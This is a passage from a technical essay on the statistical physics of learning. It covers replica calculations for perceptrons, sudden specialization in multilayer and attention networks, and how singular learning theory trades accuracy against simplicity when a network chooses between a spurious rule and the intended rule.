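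Physicists call the logarithm of the average "annealed" and the average of the logarithm "quenched". The annealed value is never smaller than the quenched one, so it gives an upper bound on the number of survivors and on the threshold. Between α ≈ 1.245 and α ≈ 1.448, the average number of wrong students grows exponentially with N even though a typical training set leaves none.

### The replica method

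Let Z be the number of students that fit a given training set, and let angle brackets stand for an average over training sets. The aim is to find ⟨ln Z⟩, which is much harder to calculate than ln⟨Z⟩. Lucibello and Malatesta work through the standard method for the binary perceptron. It starts from the identity

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (n → 0) of (1/n) ln⟨Zⁿ⟩

This holds because Zⁿ is approximately 1 + n ln Z when n is very small. It helps because Zⁿ has a simple meaning when n is a whole number: Z² counts the pairs of students that both fit the same training set, Z³ counts the triples, and so on. The n students in each group are the replicas.

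The average over training sets is now easy to compute. The examples are independent, so a particular group of n students fits all αN of them with probability P^(αN), where P is the chance that all n agree with the teacher on one random input. P depends on the weights only through the overlaps between the weight vectors, because on a random input the weighted sums of the teacher and the students follow a joint normal distribution whose correlations are those overlaps. The order parameters are Rₐ, the overlap of student a with the teacher, and qₐᵦ, the overlap between students a and b.

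Grouping the n-tuples by their overlaps gives

⟨Zⁿ⟩ ≈ ∫ dq dR exp{N · [S(q, R) + α ln P(q, R)]}

where exp(N·S) is the number of n-tuples with those overlaps. When N is large, the overlaps that maximise the bracket dominate the integral. With n = 1, this is exactly the counting argument of the previous pages: S becomes the entropy H, and P becomes 1 − arccos(R)/π.

We can't realistically find the maximum for every n without assuming something about the overlaps. The simplest assumption is replica symmetry, in which every student has the same overlap R with the teacher and every pair of students has the same overlap q. Then n appears in the formula as an ordinary variable, so we can let it go to zero. Malatesta (2023) carries out the same steps in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* for random labels, where there is no teacher and q is the only overlap.

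In the teacher-student case, q equals R. The student knows nothing that would distinguish the teacher from any other set of weights that fits, so the teacher behaves like one more randomly chosen solution. For large N, the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, divided by N, is then

max over R, min over r of { E[ln 2cosh(r + √r·z)] − r(1+R)/2 + 2α·E[Φ(u) ln Φ(u)] }

Here z is a standard normal random number, E is the average over z, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, u = z·√(R/(1−R)), and r is an auxiliary variable that comes from counting students with a given overlap. At R = 1 the expression is zero, which corresponds to a single solution, the teacher. At low α it has a higher maximum at a smaller R, where the wrong students are. This maximum falls as α grows and reaches zero at α ≈ 1.245, where R ≈ 0.69 and the error is about 26%.

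The term with α contains the average of a logarithm, where the simple count had the logarithm of an average probability. Just before the jump, one more example typically removes about 33% of the remaining students, whereas in the simple count each example removes only 25% of the last group to disappear.

### From the calculation to a proof

The physicist Györgyi obtained the value of 1.245 in 1990 with the replica method. This method takes a formula derived for whole numbers of replicas, extends it to zero, and exchanges the order of two limits. Haussler and colleagues avoided the method because, they noted, nobody had found a rigorous justification for this exchange.

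*The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) gave the first rigorous proof that such a transition occurs. It showed that, for inputs made up of +1s and −1s, 2.0821 examples per weight are enough to single out the teacher with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin, 1992) lowered the figure to 1.44797. It also proved that the average number of wrong students grows exponentially at or below this value, so the average alone can't be used to prove a lower figure.

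Lyuu and Rivin found that above 1.44797 examples per weight, the average number of wrong students shrinks exponentially in √N rather than in N. The square root comes from the near-copies of the teacher. A student with one wrong weight has an error of about 2/(π√N), so it makes about 0.64·α·√N mistakes on average over αN examples. The evidence against the near-copies therefore grows only as √N.

Haussler and colleagues reported that exhaustive computer searches for networks with up to 32 weights, which have about four billion possible students, were consistent with the replica value. Much later, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula itself in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, for a broad class of single-layer models that includes this perceptron. Their proof gradually transforms the learning problem into a much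 simpler one and tracks how the free energy changes, so it never needs a fractional number of replicas. They put the transition at about 1.249. This value and the earlier replica value come from the same formula, so the small difference between them must be numerical.

Barbier and colleagues also showed that partly discrete weights are not enough to produce a jump. In perceptrons where some of the teacher's weights are exactly zero and the others have a bell-shaped distribution, the best possible error falls smoothly. Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues (2022), in *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron*, found that the jump for binary weights still occurs when the task has three classes instead of two.

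### A learner can remain stuck above the transition

Above the critical sample ratio, the teacher is the only student that fits a typical training set, but a learner that changes its weights a few at a time may still fail to reach it. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found a range of dataset sizes in which perfect generalization coexists with a metastable "spin-glass" state. A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms can settle into many disordered arrangements of similar energy, separated by barriers. A learner in this state is stuck among sets of weights that have few training errors, because every small change increases the error.

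Kinzel describes the easiest case to calculate, in which training is very noisy. The learner often accepts changes that increase the number of training errors, and the temperature T measures how often. When T is high, the free energy per weight is

f(R) = α·arccos(R)/π − T·H((1+R)/2)

Only the ratio α/T matters, because more noise has the same effect as less data. Wrong students dominate while α/T is below 1.69. At that point the teacher's free energy becomes the lowest, but a second minimum remains among the wrong students until α/T reaches 2.08. (These figures include the temperature, so they are not comparable with thresholds for noise-free training.)

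At α/T = 1.85, for example, the free energy per weight f, in units of T, falls from 0.23 at R = 0 to 0.045 at R = 0.65, then rises to 0.070 at R = 0.94 before dropping to zero at the teacher (R = 1). A learner that starts from random weights settles at R = 0.65 and has to cross a barrier of about 0.026 per weight to get any further. The time this takes grows roughly as exp(0.026·N), which is a factor of only 13 for 100 weights but about 10¹¹ for 1,000. A large network would therefore stay at an error of 27%, even though the teacher is the better solution once α/T exceeds 1.69.

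More data eventually removes the barrier. At α/T = 2.08, the second minimum disappears at an overlap of about 0.83, and the error drops from 19% to zero. A learner that starts from random weights therefore needs more data to reach zero error than the equilibrium theory predicts, and its error just before the drop is lower.

For noise-free training, Barbier and colleagues cite early work that found metastable states up to at least α ≈ 1.628, well above the transition at 1.245. They also show that one efficient algorithm, generalized approximate message passing, finds the teacher only above about 1.493, and they leave open whether another efficient algorithm could do so with less data. A learner stuck above the transition is easy to recognise because it still gets some of its training examples wrong, whereas one that has adopted a spurious rule may make no training errors.

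### When the jump is partial, repeated or absent

Haussler and colleagues explain the transition by comparing two curves plotted against the error ε. The first is the entropy s(ε), the logarithm of the number of students with that error, divided by N. The second is −α ln(1 − ε), which measures how strongly the examples count against those students. The largest error at which the curves cross is an upper bound on the error of any student that fits the examples. As α increases, the second curve becomes steeper and the crossing moves to a lower error.

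For the binary perceptron, the entropy curve has a single hump that peaks at an error of one half. The crossing moves slowly down the hump and then leaves it, so the bound jumps to zero. If the entropy curve is higher at low errors, the crossing can land there instead, and the error jumps to a lower value that isn't zero. With two separate humps there can be two jumps. A small hump between two larger ones may have no effect, because the examples needed to eliminate the students with the highest error also eliminate those in the small hump. Haussler and colleagues call this "shadowing". Apart from the binary perceptron's, these curves are artificial, but the researchers proved that for a wide range of entropy curves one can construct a family of rules whose learning curve behaves in much the same way.

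Even within one family of rules, whether error drops suddenly can depend on which rule is correct. Haussler and colleagues consider rules of the form "answer yes if all the features on this list are present". There are N possible features, and each is present in half of the inputs at random. Suppose the correct list is empty, so the answer is always yes. Each example rules out the features absent from it, which are about half of those still possible. With 1,000 features, about 31 are left after five examples, and a student that requires all of them is wrong almost every time. After 20 examples, the chance that any feature is left is about one in a thousand, so the student is almost certainly perfect. The transition comes at about log₂ N examples, which here is ten.

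Suppose instead that the correct answer is always no. A student that requires one feature is wrong on half the inputs, but a student that requires ten features is wrong on only one in 1,024. Because many students have small errors, the error declines gradually, even though the rules and inputs are the same as before. The error drops suddenly in the first case because there are no almost-correct rules, since even a list with a single feature is wrong on half the inputs.

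Error can also fall from chance level to zero at a single threshold. Barbier and colleagues analyse a network with binary weights that gives one answer if its weighted sum is close to zero and the other if it is far from zero in either direction. When both answers are equally common, even an ideal learner does no better than chance below one label per weight (α = 1), but above that it can be perfect. No network with binary weights and two possible answers could be learned perfectly from fewer labels, because the N weights contain N bits of information and each label provides at most one. The ordinary perceptron needs about 1.245 labels per weight because its labels become partly predictable as the student improves, and the information each provides falls from one bit at the start to about 0.57 bits just before the jump.

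All these cases assume that some student matches the teacher exactly. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, also studied teachers that no student can match. They found that the annealed count is a good approximation when a perfect student exists, but generally fails to predict the shape of the learning curve otherwise. In networks with continuous weights and smooth responses, the error eventually falls as a power of the number of examples. Discontinuous transitions to perfect generalization appeared only in networks without this smoothness, and only for rules that the student could represent exactly. Large language models have continuous weights, so this mechanism does not carry over to them directly.

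### Many wrong students do not make a spurious rule

The students that survive until the transition have little in common. Because q equals R, two randomly chosen survivors overlap with each other only as much as each overlaps with the teacher. Just before the jump, they disagree on about 26% of inputs, as often as each disagrees with the teacher. The survivors do not all make the same mistake on any particular kind of input, whereas models that follow the same spurious rule should make the same mistakes.

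A single wrong rule would also disappear much sooner. If it is wrong on 25% of inputs, its chance of fitting 100 random examples is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, whether the network has a hundred weights or a billion. In a large network, 100 examples is a sample ratio α close to zero. The wrong students in the perceptron last until α ≈ 1.245 only because their number grows exponentially with N. For a single wrong rule with the same error to last, the inductive bias would have to favor it from the start by about 0.42 bits for each example it must survive, or 0.42·N bits to reach α = 1.

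A spurious rule can survive much longer if examples that distinguish it from the correct rule are rare, but the standard perceptron model also excludes this case. Its inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the rate at which examples contradict a wrong student depends only on the angle between the student and the teacher.

Of the cases Haussler and colleagues describe, an entropy curve with two humps comes closest to a choice between strategies. One hump could represent a spurious rule and all the sets of weights that approximate it. The binary perceptron's curve has only one hump, so more data can take the perceptron from a disordered set of wrong students to the teacher, but not from one coherent rule to another.

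## Do richer networks change strategy as data grow?

Networks with hidden units can share a coherent strategy before they learn the teacher's weights, unlike the wrong students of a perceptron. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, and the output combines the units' results. With few examples, all the hidden units compute nearly the same thing, and together they roughly approximate the teacher. With more examples, each comes to match a particular unit in the teacher, which physicists call specialization. Attention layers, which let a language model relate the words of a text to one another, can change in a similar way, from weighting words by their position to weighting them by their meaning.

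### When every hidden unit does the same job

In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr analysed a network that learns from a teacher of the same design. The network adds up the outputs of K hidden units. Each unit has N continuous weights and passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth S-shaped function, so the network outputs a number instead of a yes or no.

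R is the overlap between a student unit and the teacher unit it matches best, and S is its overlap with each of the other teacher units. The difference Δ = R − S measures how far the student has specialized. When Δ is 0, each student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit, and the student is unspecialized. When the student is identical to the teacher, Δ is 1.

An unspecialized student can still be quite accurate. An S-shaped function is nearly straight for small inputs, so most of the teacher's output is a weighted sum of the inputs, which the student can reproduce without specializing. For large K, the error formula of Biehl and colleagues gives 1/3 for a student with random weights and 1/3 − 1/π, or about 0.015, for the best unspecialized student, which is about 95% lower. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the individual units, which only a specialized student can reproduce.

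During training, the error often falls quickly, then plateaus for a long time while the hidden units remain interchangeable, and falls again once they specialize. Biehl and colleagues attribute both these plateaus and the transitions that occur as the dataset grows to the same symmetry. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the network's output, so the data don't determine which student unit should match which teacher unit.

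They calculated the transitions for very noisy training. Their α is the number of examples per weight divided by the training temperature, like the α/T in Kinzel's example. With two hidden units, specialization begins at α ≈ 23.7 and is continuous. Δ grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, and the learning curve has a kink but no jump. With three or more units the transition is first-order:

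| Hidden units | Specialized solution appears (α) | Specialized solution becomes the best (α) | Unspecialized solution disappears (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| K, when K is very large | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

The difference comes from a symmetry that only networks with two units have. With two units, swapping R and S only changes which teacher unit each student unit follows, so the free energy is the same for Δ and −Δ, and its minimum can move gradually away from zero. With three or more units, the swap gives a different arrangement, in which each student unit overlaps with all the teacher units except one, so the free energy lacks this symmetry.

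For very many hidden units, we can see why the change has to be a jump. The free energy per hidden unit is then

f(Δ) = α·[1/3 − 1/π − (2·arcsin(Δ/2) − Δ)/π] − ½·ln(1 − Δ²)

The first term is α times the error, which falls as the units specialize. The second is a penalty for how few specialized students there are. For small Δ, the reduction in error grows as Δ³ but the penalty grows as Δ², so a small enough Δ always adds more to the second term than it takes from the first. The two changes balance at α ≈ 380 for Δ = 0.1, 84 for Δ = 0.5, 69 for Δ = 0.75 and 78 for Δ = 0.9. As the data grow, specialization therefore first becomes favorable at Δ ≈ 0.75, and Δ jumps there from zero. Slightly specialized students remain worse than unspecialized ones long afterwards, so the unspecialized solution persists as a metastable state. With 100 hidden units it would last until α ≈ 1,260, about 18 times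 the value at which it stops being the best.

The error falls from 0.015 to 0.009 at this jump. This drop is less than 2% of a random student's initial error, so it could be hard to see on an ordinary learning curve even though every hidden unit has changed its function.

Biehl and colleagues found the same two states in simulations with 50 inputs and two or four hidden units, at a lower temperature. The overlaps formed a single group at small α and split into two groups at larger α, one for the matching teacher unit and one for the others.

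### What decides whether the change is a jump

The perceptron's error dropped suddenly to zero only with binary weights, but in a network with hidden units the error can drop suddenly without them. Schwarze and Hertz (1993) analysed networks whose output is the majority vote of many hidden units. They found that the error levels off above zero when the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs, then drops discontinuously when it is proportional to the number of weights, whether the weights are binary or continuous. For a network with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden units, the first stage would take thousands of examples and the second tens of thousands. An experimenter who stopped after the first stage could easily mistake the plateau for the network's lowest achievable error.

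How a network combines the outputs of its hidden units also affects when it starts to generalize. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* (Schottky and Krey, 1997) compares networks whose hidden units each receive a separate part of the input and output +1 or −1. A network that outputs the majority value starts to generalize with the first few examples, but a parity machine, which multiplies the hidden units' outputs, does no better than chance until α passes a critical value, an effect researchers call the "Aha effect".

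Partial progress gives the parity machine almost no advantage, so the data can't guide it to the teacher's rule step by step. Suppose the student has three hidden units, each with an overlap of 0.1 with its counterpart in the teacher. Each unit then agrees with its counterpart on 53% of inputs. The majority votes of student and teacher agree on 52.4% of inputs, but the products of their hidden units' outputs agree on only 50.01%. Schottky and Krey found that most of these transitions persist when the examples are noisy, and that the noise often has the same effect as a smaller α.

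Whether specialization is sudden also depends on the response function of the hidden units. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, units with an S-shaped response specialize discontinuously at every noise level studied. ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones, specialize continuously when training is noisy but discontinuously when it is nearly noise-free. Simulations with 500 inputs and ten hidden units agreed well with the predicted errors. However, networks trained by ordinary gradient descent from random weights specialized late, at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU units and 2.5 for S-shaped ones.

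With little noise and a weak penalty on large weights, the same theory has a third solution, memorisation. Students trained on the same data then learn hidden units that resemble each other's but not the teacher's. The perceptron has no such shared wrong solution. The memorised solution probably isn't a spurious rule in the usual sense, though, because the inputs are random and contain no misleading pattern that would recur in a new dataset.

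The best strength for the weight penalty changes abruptly as data are added. Below the specialization threshold, a strong penalty is best because it prevents memorisation. Above the threshold, the penalty has to be far weaker, or the hidden units can't align with the teacher's. A penalty tuned on a small dataset could therefore keep a network in the crude solution even when there are enough data to learn a better one.

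### A smooth learning curve can hide many jumps

The networks discussed so far have far fewer hidden units than inputs. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks with about as many hidden units as inputs, trained on a number of examples comparable to the number of weights. With few examples, the student learns the best approximation of the teacher that uses only single inputs and products of two inputs. This quadratic approximation does not depend on details such as whether the teacher's weights are binary or continuous, so the student's error is the same in both cases. Past a critical sample ratio, the student's hidden units begin to align with individual units of the teacher.

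If the response function is tanh, an S-shaped curve with no quadratic component, the approximation is a weighted sum of the inputs. The student has already learned this sum perfectly, so its error stays flat as data are added until it drops suddenly at the transition. For other response functions, the error also falls before the transition, as the student refines the quadratic part.

Hidden units that contribute more to the teacher's output specialize first. In one example, half of the teacher's units contributed three times as much as the other half. The strong half specialized first, and the weak half followed at about ten examples per weight, with a smaller drop in error. When all units contribute equally, they specialize together. Barbier and colleagues also found that the theory described networks trained on images of handwritten digits, although a teacher network still supplied the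 labels.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, worked out the case in which every unit of the teacher has a different strength. They call each unit's weight vector a feature. With n examples and d inputs, an ideal student can learn feature i only if

(n/d)·vᵢ² / (σ² + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the response function. Here vᵢ is the strength of the feature, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and ε is the student's remaining error, which acts as extra noise. As n grows, the features cross the threshold one after another, and the overlap with each jumps from zero.

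If the strengths fall as 1/i, the tenth feature is a tenth as strong as the first. The number of learned features then grows as the square root of n, so learning ten times as many takes about a hundred times the data. The error falls as 1/√n while the student is learning new features, and as 1/n once it has learned them all. A large network makes so many jumps, over such a wide range of dataset sizes, that together they look like a smooth power law. A gradual learning curve is therefore only weak evidence against sudden changes inside the network.

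Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, on a teacher with 100 hidden units and 200 inputs. Students of about the right width improved with data at close to the predicted rates, except that they never learned about 5% of the weakest features. The derivation is not rigorous. The simulations of the ideal student started with the teacher's weights for every feature that the theory counts as learnable, so they test how closely the student matches the teacher on those features but not how many it can learn. The jumps also depend on a response function with no quadratic component, and in a version with a single feature, ReLU gives no transition.

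Layers can also change at different dataset sizes, but the order varies between models. In the deep networks studied by Barbier and colleagues, the first hidden layer needs the least data. In the two-layer attention model of *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025), the student recovers the second layer's weights first.

### An attention layer that switches from position to meaning

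Specialization replaces a crude version of a rule with a better one. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which the two solutions use different information. That case is therefore the closest solved example of a choice between rules.

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of d numbers. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens in the text. The weights form the attention matrix, with one row for each token. Attention is positional if the weights depend on the tokens' positions in the text, and semantic if they depend on what the tokens are.

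In the main example, every sentence has two tokens, each a random vector. The teacher's attention matrix is

(1−ω)·softmax(x·w\*·w\*ᵀ·xᵀ/d) + ω·A

Here x holds the two tokens and w\* is a fixed random vector with d entries. Each token's score is its dot product with w\*, divided by √d. Softmax turns the products of these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 in each row. The fixed matrix A assigns 60% of each token's weight to the token itself and 40% to the other, whatever the tokens are. The parameter ω runs from 0, where the task is purely semantic, to 1, where it is purely positional.

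At ω = 0.3, for instance, a token puts about 62% of its weight on itself if its score is 0.5 and the other token's is −0.5, but only 53% if both scores are 0.5. A purely positional rule must use the same weights for every sentence, so the best it can do here is the average, about 57% on the token itself and 43% on the other.

The student is also an attention layer, with a single trainable vector w in place of w\*. Before it computes the scores, it adds a positional encoding to each token, a fixed vector p₁ for the first position and −p₁ for the second. Two order parameters show what it has learned. The overlap between w and p₁ is m, and the overlap between w and w\* is θ. The student's loss, which combines its squared error on the n training sentences with a small penalty on large weights, has two relevant minima:

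| Solution | m (overlap with position) | θ (overlap with meaning) | Lowest loss when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | above zero | zero | α is below α_c |
| Semantic | zero | above zero | α is above α_c |

Here α = n/d is the number of sentences per trainable weight. In the limit of large d, the global minimum switches from the positional to the semantic solution at a critical value α_c. The transition is first-order because both order parameters jump there, one to zero and the other from zero.

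Cui and colleagues describe the positional solution as the simpler of the two. A likely reason it wins on small datasets is that the direction p₁ is part of the student's design and appears in every sentence, whereas the student has to estimate w\* from random tokens. With few sentences per dimension, an estimate of d numbers mostly reflects accidents of the training set.

The critical value α_c generally rises with ω. The part of the target that depends on the tokens is proportional to 1−ω, so the squared error a student makes by ignoring it is proportional to (1−ω)². Raising ω from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces this factor from 0.49 to 0.25, roughly halving the semantic solution's advantage. The student then needs more sentences before that advantage outweighs the difficulty of finding w\*.

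### What the simulations tested

Cui and colleagues checked the theory at ω = 0.3 with tokens of 1,000 numbers, averaging over 24 random instances of the problem. They ran gradient descent on the full training set for 5,000 steps, starting once from p₁ and once from w\*, and compared the final losses. The theory correctly predicted which loss was lower, and the measured overlaps and test errors also agreed well with it.

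They repeated the experiment at α = 1.5, varying the token dimension d from 10 to 500. As d increased, the overlaps from different runs clustered more tightly around two separate points, one for each solution. This supports the claim that the two minima are distinct in large systems. The experiment doesn't test whether the switch at α_c becomes sharper as d increases.

The switch also occurred in several variants of the model. It took more data when the two tokens were correlated, or when the student had separate weight vectors for the token that attends and the token that receives attention. Real language models use separate weights for these two roles. Adding a trainable matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging made little difference. A student with two weight vectors instead of one gave noisier results but a similar overall pattern.

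To measure how much the semantic solution helps, Cui and colleagues compared the student with a baseline that learns one fixed attention matrix. For two-token sentences, the baseline has only four parameters, so thousands of sentences are enough to bring it close to its best possible performance. Below α_c, the student did worse than this baseline in the main example. Its positional solution still lets the content of the tokens affect the scores, but with θ = 0 this effect is unrelated to the target. The student overtakes the baseline only above a second threshold, α_l, which was at least as large as α_c in every setting they tried. Between the two thresholds, the student has learned the semantic solution but has not yet estimated w\* accurately enough to benefit fully from it.

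These results describe the minima of the loss but give little evidence about whether training finds them. Starting at w\* requires knowing the answer in advance. When Cui and colleagues started from random weights and trained with Adam at α = 2, some runs reached the positional minimum, some the semantic one, and others neither. With larger d, fewer runs reached the semantic minimum than the positional one, and many reached neither. Unlike a language model, their model has only one layer, one attention head and random tokens. Their derivation also assumes without proof that a certain algorithm converges.

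### From averaging to copying

In a second solved attention model, the same task can produce either a jump or a gradual change. The network in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reads a sequence and must output the previous token at each position. This copying is the first step of an induction head, a circuit that lets language models continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text.

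The crude strategy is to attend equally to the whole sequence. For the sequence A B B C, it gives one quarter A, one half B and one quarter C at every position. The correct strategy attends only to the previous token. The theory describes the attention matrix with two order parameters, one for the uniform pattern and one for the copying pattern, and predicts the most probable combination of the two given the data and the network's prior.

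With standard softmax attention, the best solution jumps from near-uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, and the loss drops abruptly. With linear attention, a simplified kind that leaves out the softmax, the network shifts continuously from ignoring the sequence at 20 training sequences to attending to all of it equally at 100. The copying pattern then emerges gradually, from faint at 300 to sharp at 800, without a critical value. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the transition by sampling networks from the theoretical distribution and by training them with Adam.

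Since both networks had the same task, the difference must come from the attention function. The theory replaces the actual training set with an average over all possible sequences, an approximation that assumes high noise.

### Is the positional solution a spurious rule?

In one respect, learning in these attention models is much more like choosing a rule than learning in the perceptron is. The positional solution is a coherent strategy, so two students that learn it should make similar mistakes.

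But the positional solution fits the training data worse, and nearly every sentence provides some evidence against it. At ω = 0.3, it makes a token put 57% of its weight on itself, while the target is 62% in one sentence and 53% in the next. In the copying task, averaging over the whole sequence fits even worse, because it gives the wrong answer at most positions. Designers would notice either failure in the ordinary test error, but they can't rely on that error to reveal a spurious rule, which can match the intended one exactly on 999 examples out of 1,000.

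Raising ω makes the two solutions harder to tell apart by shrinking their disagreement on every sentence, not by making disagreements rarer. At ω = 1 they no longer disagree, but there is also no semantic rule left, since the target no longer depends on what the tokens are. The model therefore has no setting in which two different rules fit the training data equally well and disagree only on new data.

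Nguyen and Barbier's model has no rare features, meaning ones that affect the output on only a few inputs, but extrapolating from its staircase gives a rough idea of how rarity would affect learning. The data needed to learn a feature grow in proportion to 1/vᵢ², and vᵢ² is proportional to the feature's share of the variation in the teacher's output. If a feature affected the output on only one input in a thousand, its share would be about a thousand times smaller, and the student would need about a thousand times as much data. This agrees with the ideal learner that chooses between two rules, for which only the number of disambiguating examples matters.

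The direction of the switch also comes from how Cui and colleagues built the task. The student moves to the semantic solution because the labels contain a semantic component. Suppose the designers had wanted attention to depend on position alone, and a systematic error had introduced the semantic component into the labels. For any ω at which the transition exists, more data would then move the global minimum from the intended rule to the spurious one, as labelling errors can do for the ideal learner.

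## How do accuracy and simplicity trade off as data grow?

The solved attention models learn a crude solution from small datasets and a more accurate one from large datasets. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes the same trade-off for a much wider class of models, without assuming random inputs or a teacher network. It predicts the dataset size at which one solution replaces another, mainly from each solution's loss and its learning coefficient λ, a measure of its complexity. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

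The learner in this theory starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of its parameters, and updates it by Bayes' theorem to get the posterior. The ideal learner discussed earlier compared two fixed rules, but here each rule corresponds to a region of parameter settings, and its probability depends partly on the region's size.

### How many parameters does a solution really use?

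Classical statistics assumes that every parameter setting gives a different model, and that the loss rises in all directions from a single best setting, like the sides of a bowl. With one parameter w and an excess loss of w², the settings within ε of the lowest loss form an interval of length 2√ε. With d parameters, they fill a volume proportional to ε^(d/2).

Neural networks violate both assumptions. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value without affecting the output. The best settings therefore form lines, surfaces or more complicated shapes that can cross each other. Models like this are called singular.

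*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with two parameters, a and b, and an excess loss of a²b². The loss is lowest wherever a or b is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The area where the loss is within ε of its minimum shrinks roughly as ε^(1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas for a bowl-shaped loss it would shrink as ε.

The learning coefficient λ is the exponent in this relationship. Halving the permitted excess loss divides the volume by about 2 to the power λ, so *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the excess loss. A classical model with d parameters has λ = d/2. If a network has ten parameters but its loss near some solution is a sum of only eight squares, two parameters don't affect the loss there and λ is 4. A lower λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that more settings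 implement it almost equally well.

### The dataset size at which accuracy wins

After n examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the best nearby loss L by much more than 1/n has lost nearly all its probability. The settings that remain fill a volume of about n^(−λ), so the probability of the whole region is roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the region's free energy:

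F ≈ n·L + λ·ln n

The region with the lowest free energy dominates, as in the perceptron. The full expansion also has a term in ln ln n and a constant that depends partly on the prior.

Suppose the spurious rule is simpler and the intended rule more accurate. Let Δλ be the difference between their learning coefficients and ΔL the difference between their losses. The free energies are equal when n·ΔL = Δλ·ln n, or

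n / ln n = Δλ / ΔL

For n above 3, the left-hand side increases with n, so the simpler rule dominates when n is below the crossing point and the more accurate rule dominates when n is above it.

If Δλ is 50 and ΔL is 0.01 nats, the accurate rule overtakes the simpler one when n/ln n reaches 5,000, at about 54,500 examples. Up to 5,000 examples, more data increases the simpler rule's lead, which peaks at about 376 nats. The lead then shrinks slowly, but the switch is quick. Near the crossing, each additional example shifts the log odds towards the accurate rule by about 0.009 nats on average, so that rule's probability rises from 5% to 95% within about 650 examples.

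With a tenth of the loss gap, 0.001 nats, the crossing moves to about 670,000 examples, roughly 12 times as many. A gap this small is easy to produce if the rules rarely disagree. When 10% of labels are wrong, each disambiguating example contributes an average of 1.76 nats (the 2.54 bits of the earlier calculation), so a gap of 0.01 nats corresponds to one disambiguating example in 176. The table keeps Δλ at 50:

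| Share of disambiguating examples | Loss gap (nats) | Critical dataset size | Disambiguating examples it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 176 | 0.01 | 54,500 | 310 |
| 1 in 1,760 | 0.001 | 670,000 | 380 |
| 1 in 17,600 | 0.0001 | 7.9 million | 450 |
| None | 0 | None | None |

Unlike the ideal learner with two fixed rules, this one needs more disambiguating examples as they become rarer, because the examples on which the rules agree also strengthen the simpler rule. But making disambiguating examples a hundred times rarer raises the number required by less than half.

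The formula also gives no fixed critical sample ratio. If Δλ were 100 times larger in a larger network and the loss gap stayed at 0.01, the critical dataset size would rise from 54,500 to 7.9 million, a factor of about 146. The number of examples per parameter would therefore rise slowly with network size.

### When both rules fit equally well

If the two rules have exactly the same loss, the odds in favour of the simpler one grow as n to the power Δλ. With Δλ = 2, ten times the data multiplies the odds by 100. With Δλ = 50, doubling the data multiplies them by about 10¹⁵. This is the most worrying case for spurious rules, because collecting more data from the same mix keeps increasing the odds in favour of a simple spurious rule.

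Examples on which the rules agree have this effect because a network must tune its parameters to implement a rule, and more data require finer tuning. The parameter region with the higher λ shrinks faster, even though both rules predict every label equally well.

More data can reverse the preference even when no example distinguishes the two rules. Suppose the constant terms favor the intended rule by 20 nats, but its λ is 2 higher than the other rule's. The odds are even when 2·ln n = 20, at about 22,000 examples. The intended rule's probability falls gradually, from 95% at 5,000 examples to 5% at 96,000. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data.

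All this favours the intended rule if it is the simpler one. But as Levine points out, the theory doesn't imply that the solution with the lowest λ is the intended one.

The learning coefficient also depends on the mix of examples, and Wang and Murfet used this to change which rule a network learns. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested parentheses, but left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting, as intended, or by only comparing the two counts. On the omitted kind of sequence, 100 networks averaged 31% accuracy, so most had learned to compare the counts.

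Wang and Murfet then added sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Both rules reject these sequences, but adding them raised the estimated λ of the nesting solutions and hardly changed that of the counting solutions. Average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell to 0.4%. Adding a different set of sequences, with nearly equal counts, raised average accuracy to 50%. This second set lowered the estimated λ of both kinds of solution, nesting more than counting, although the researchers had expected it to make counting more complex.

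Examples on which two rules agree can therefore change which of those rules a trained network learns. But Wang and Murfet varied both the kind and the number of examples, so their experiment doesn't test whether the odds grow as n to the power Δλ.

### A test with pentagons and hexagons

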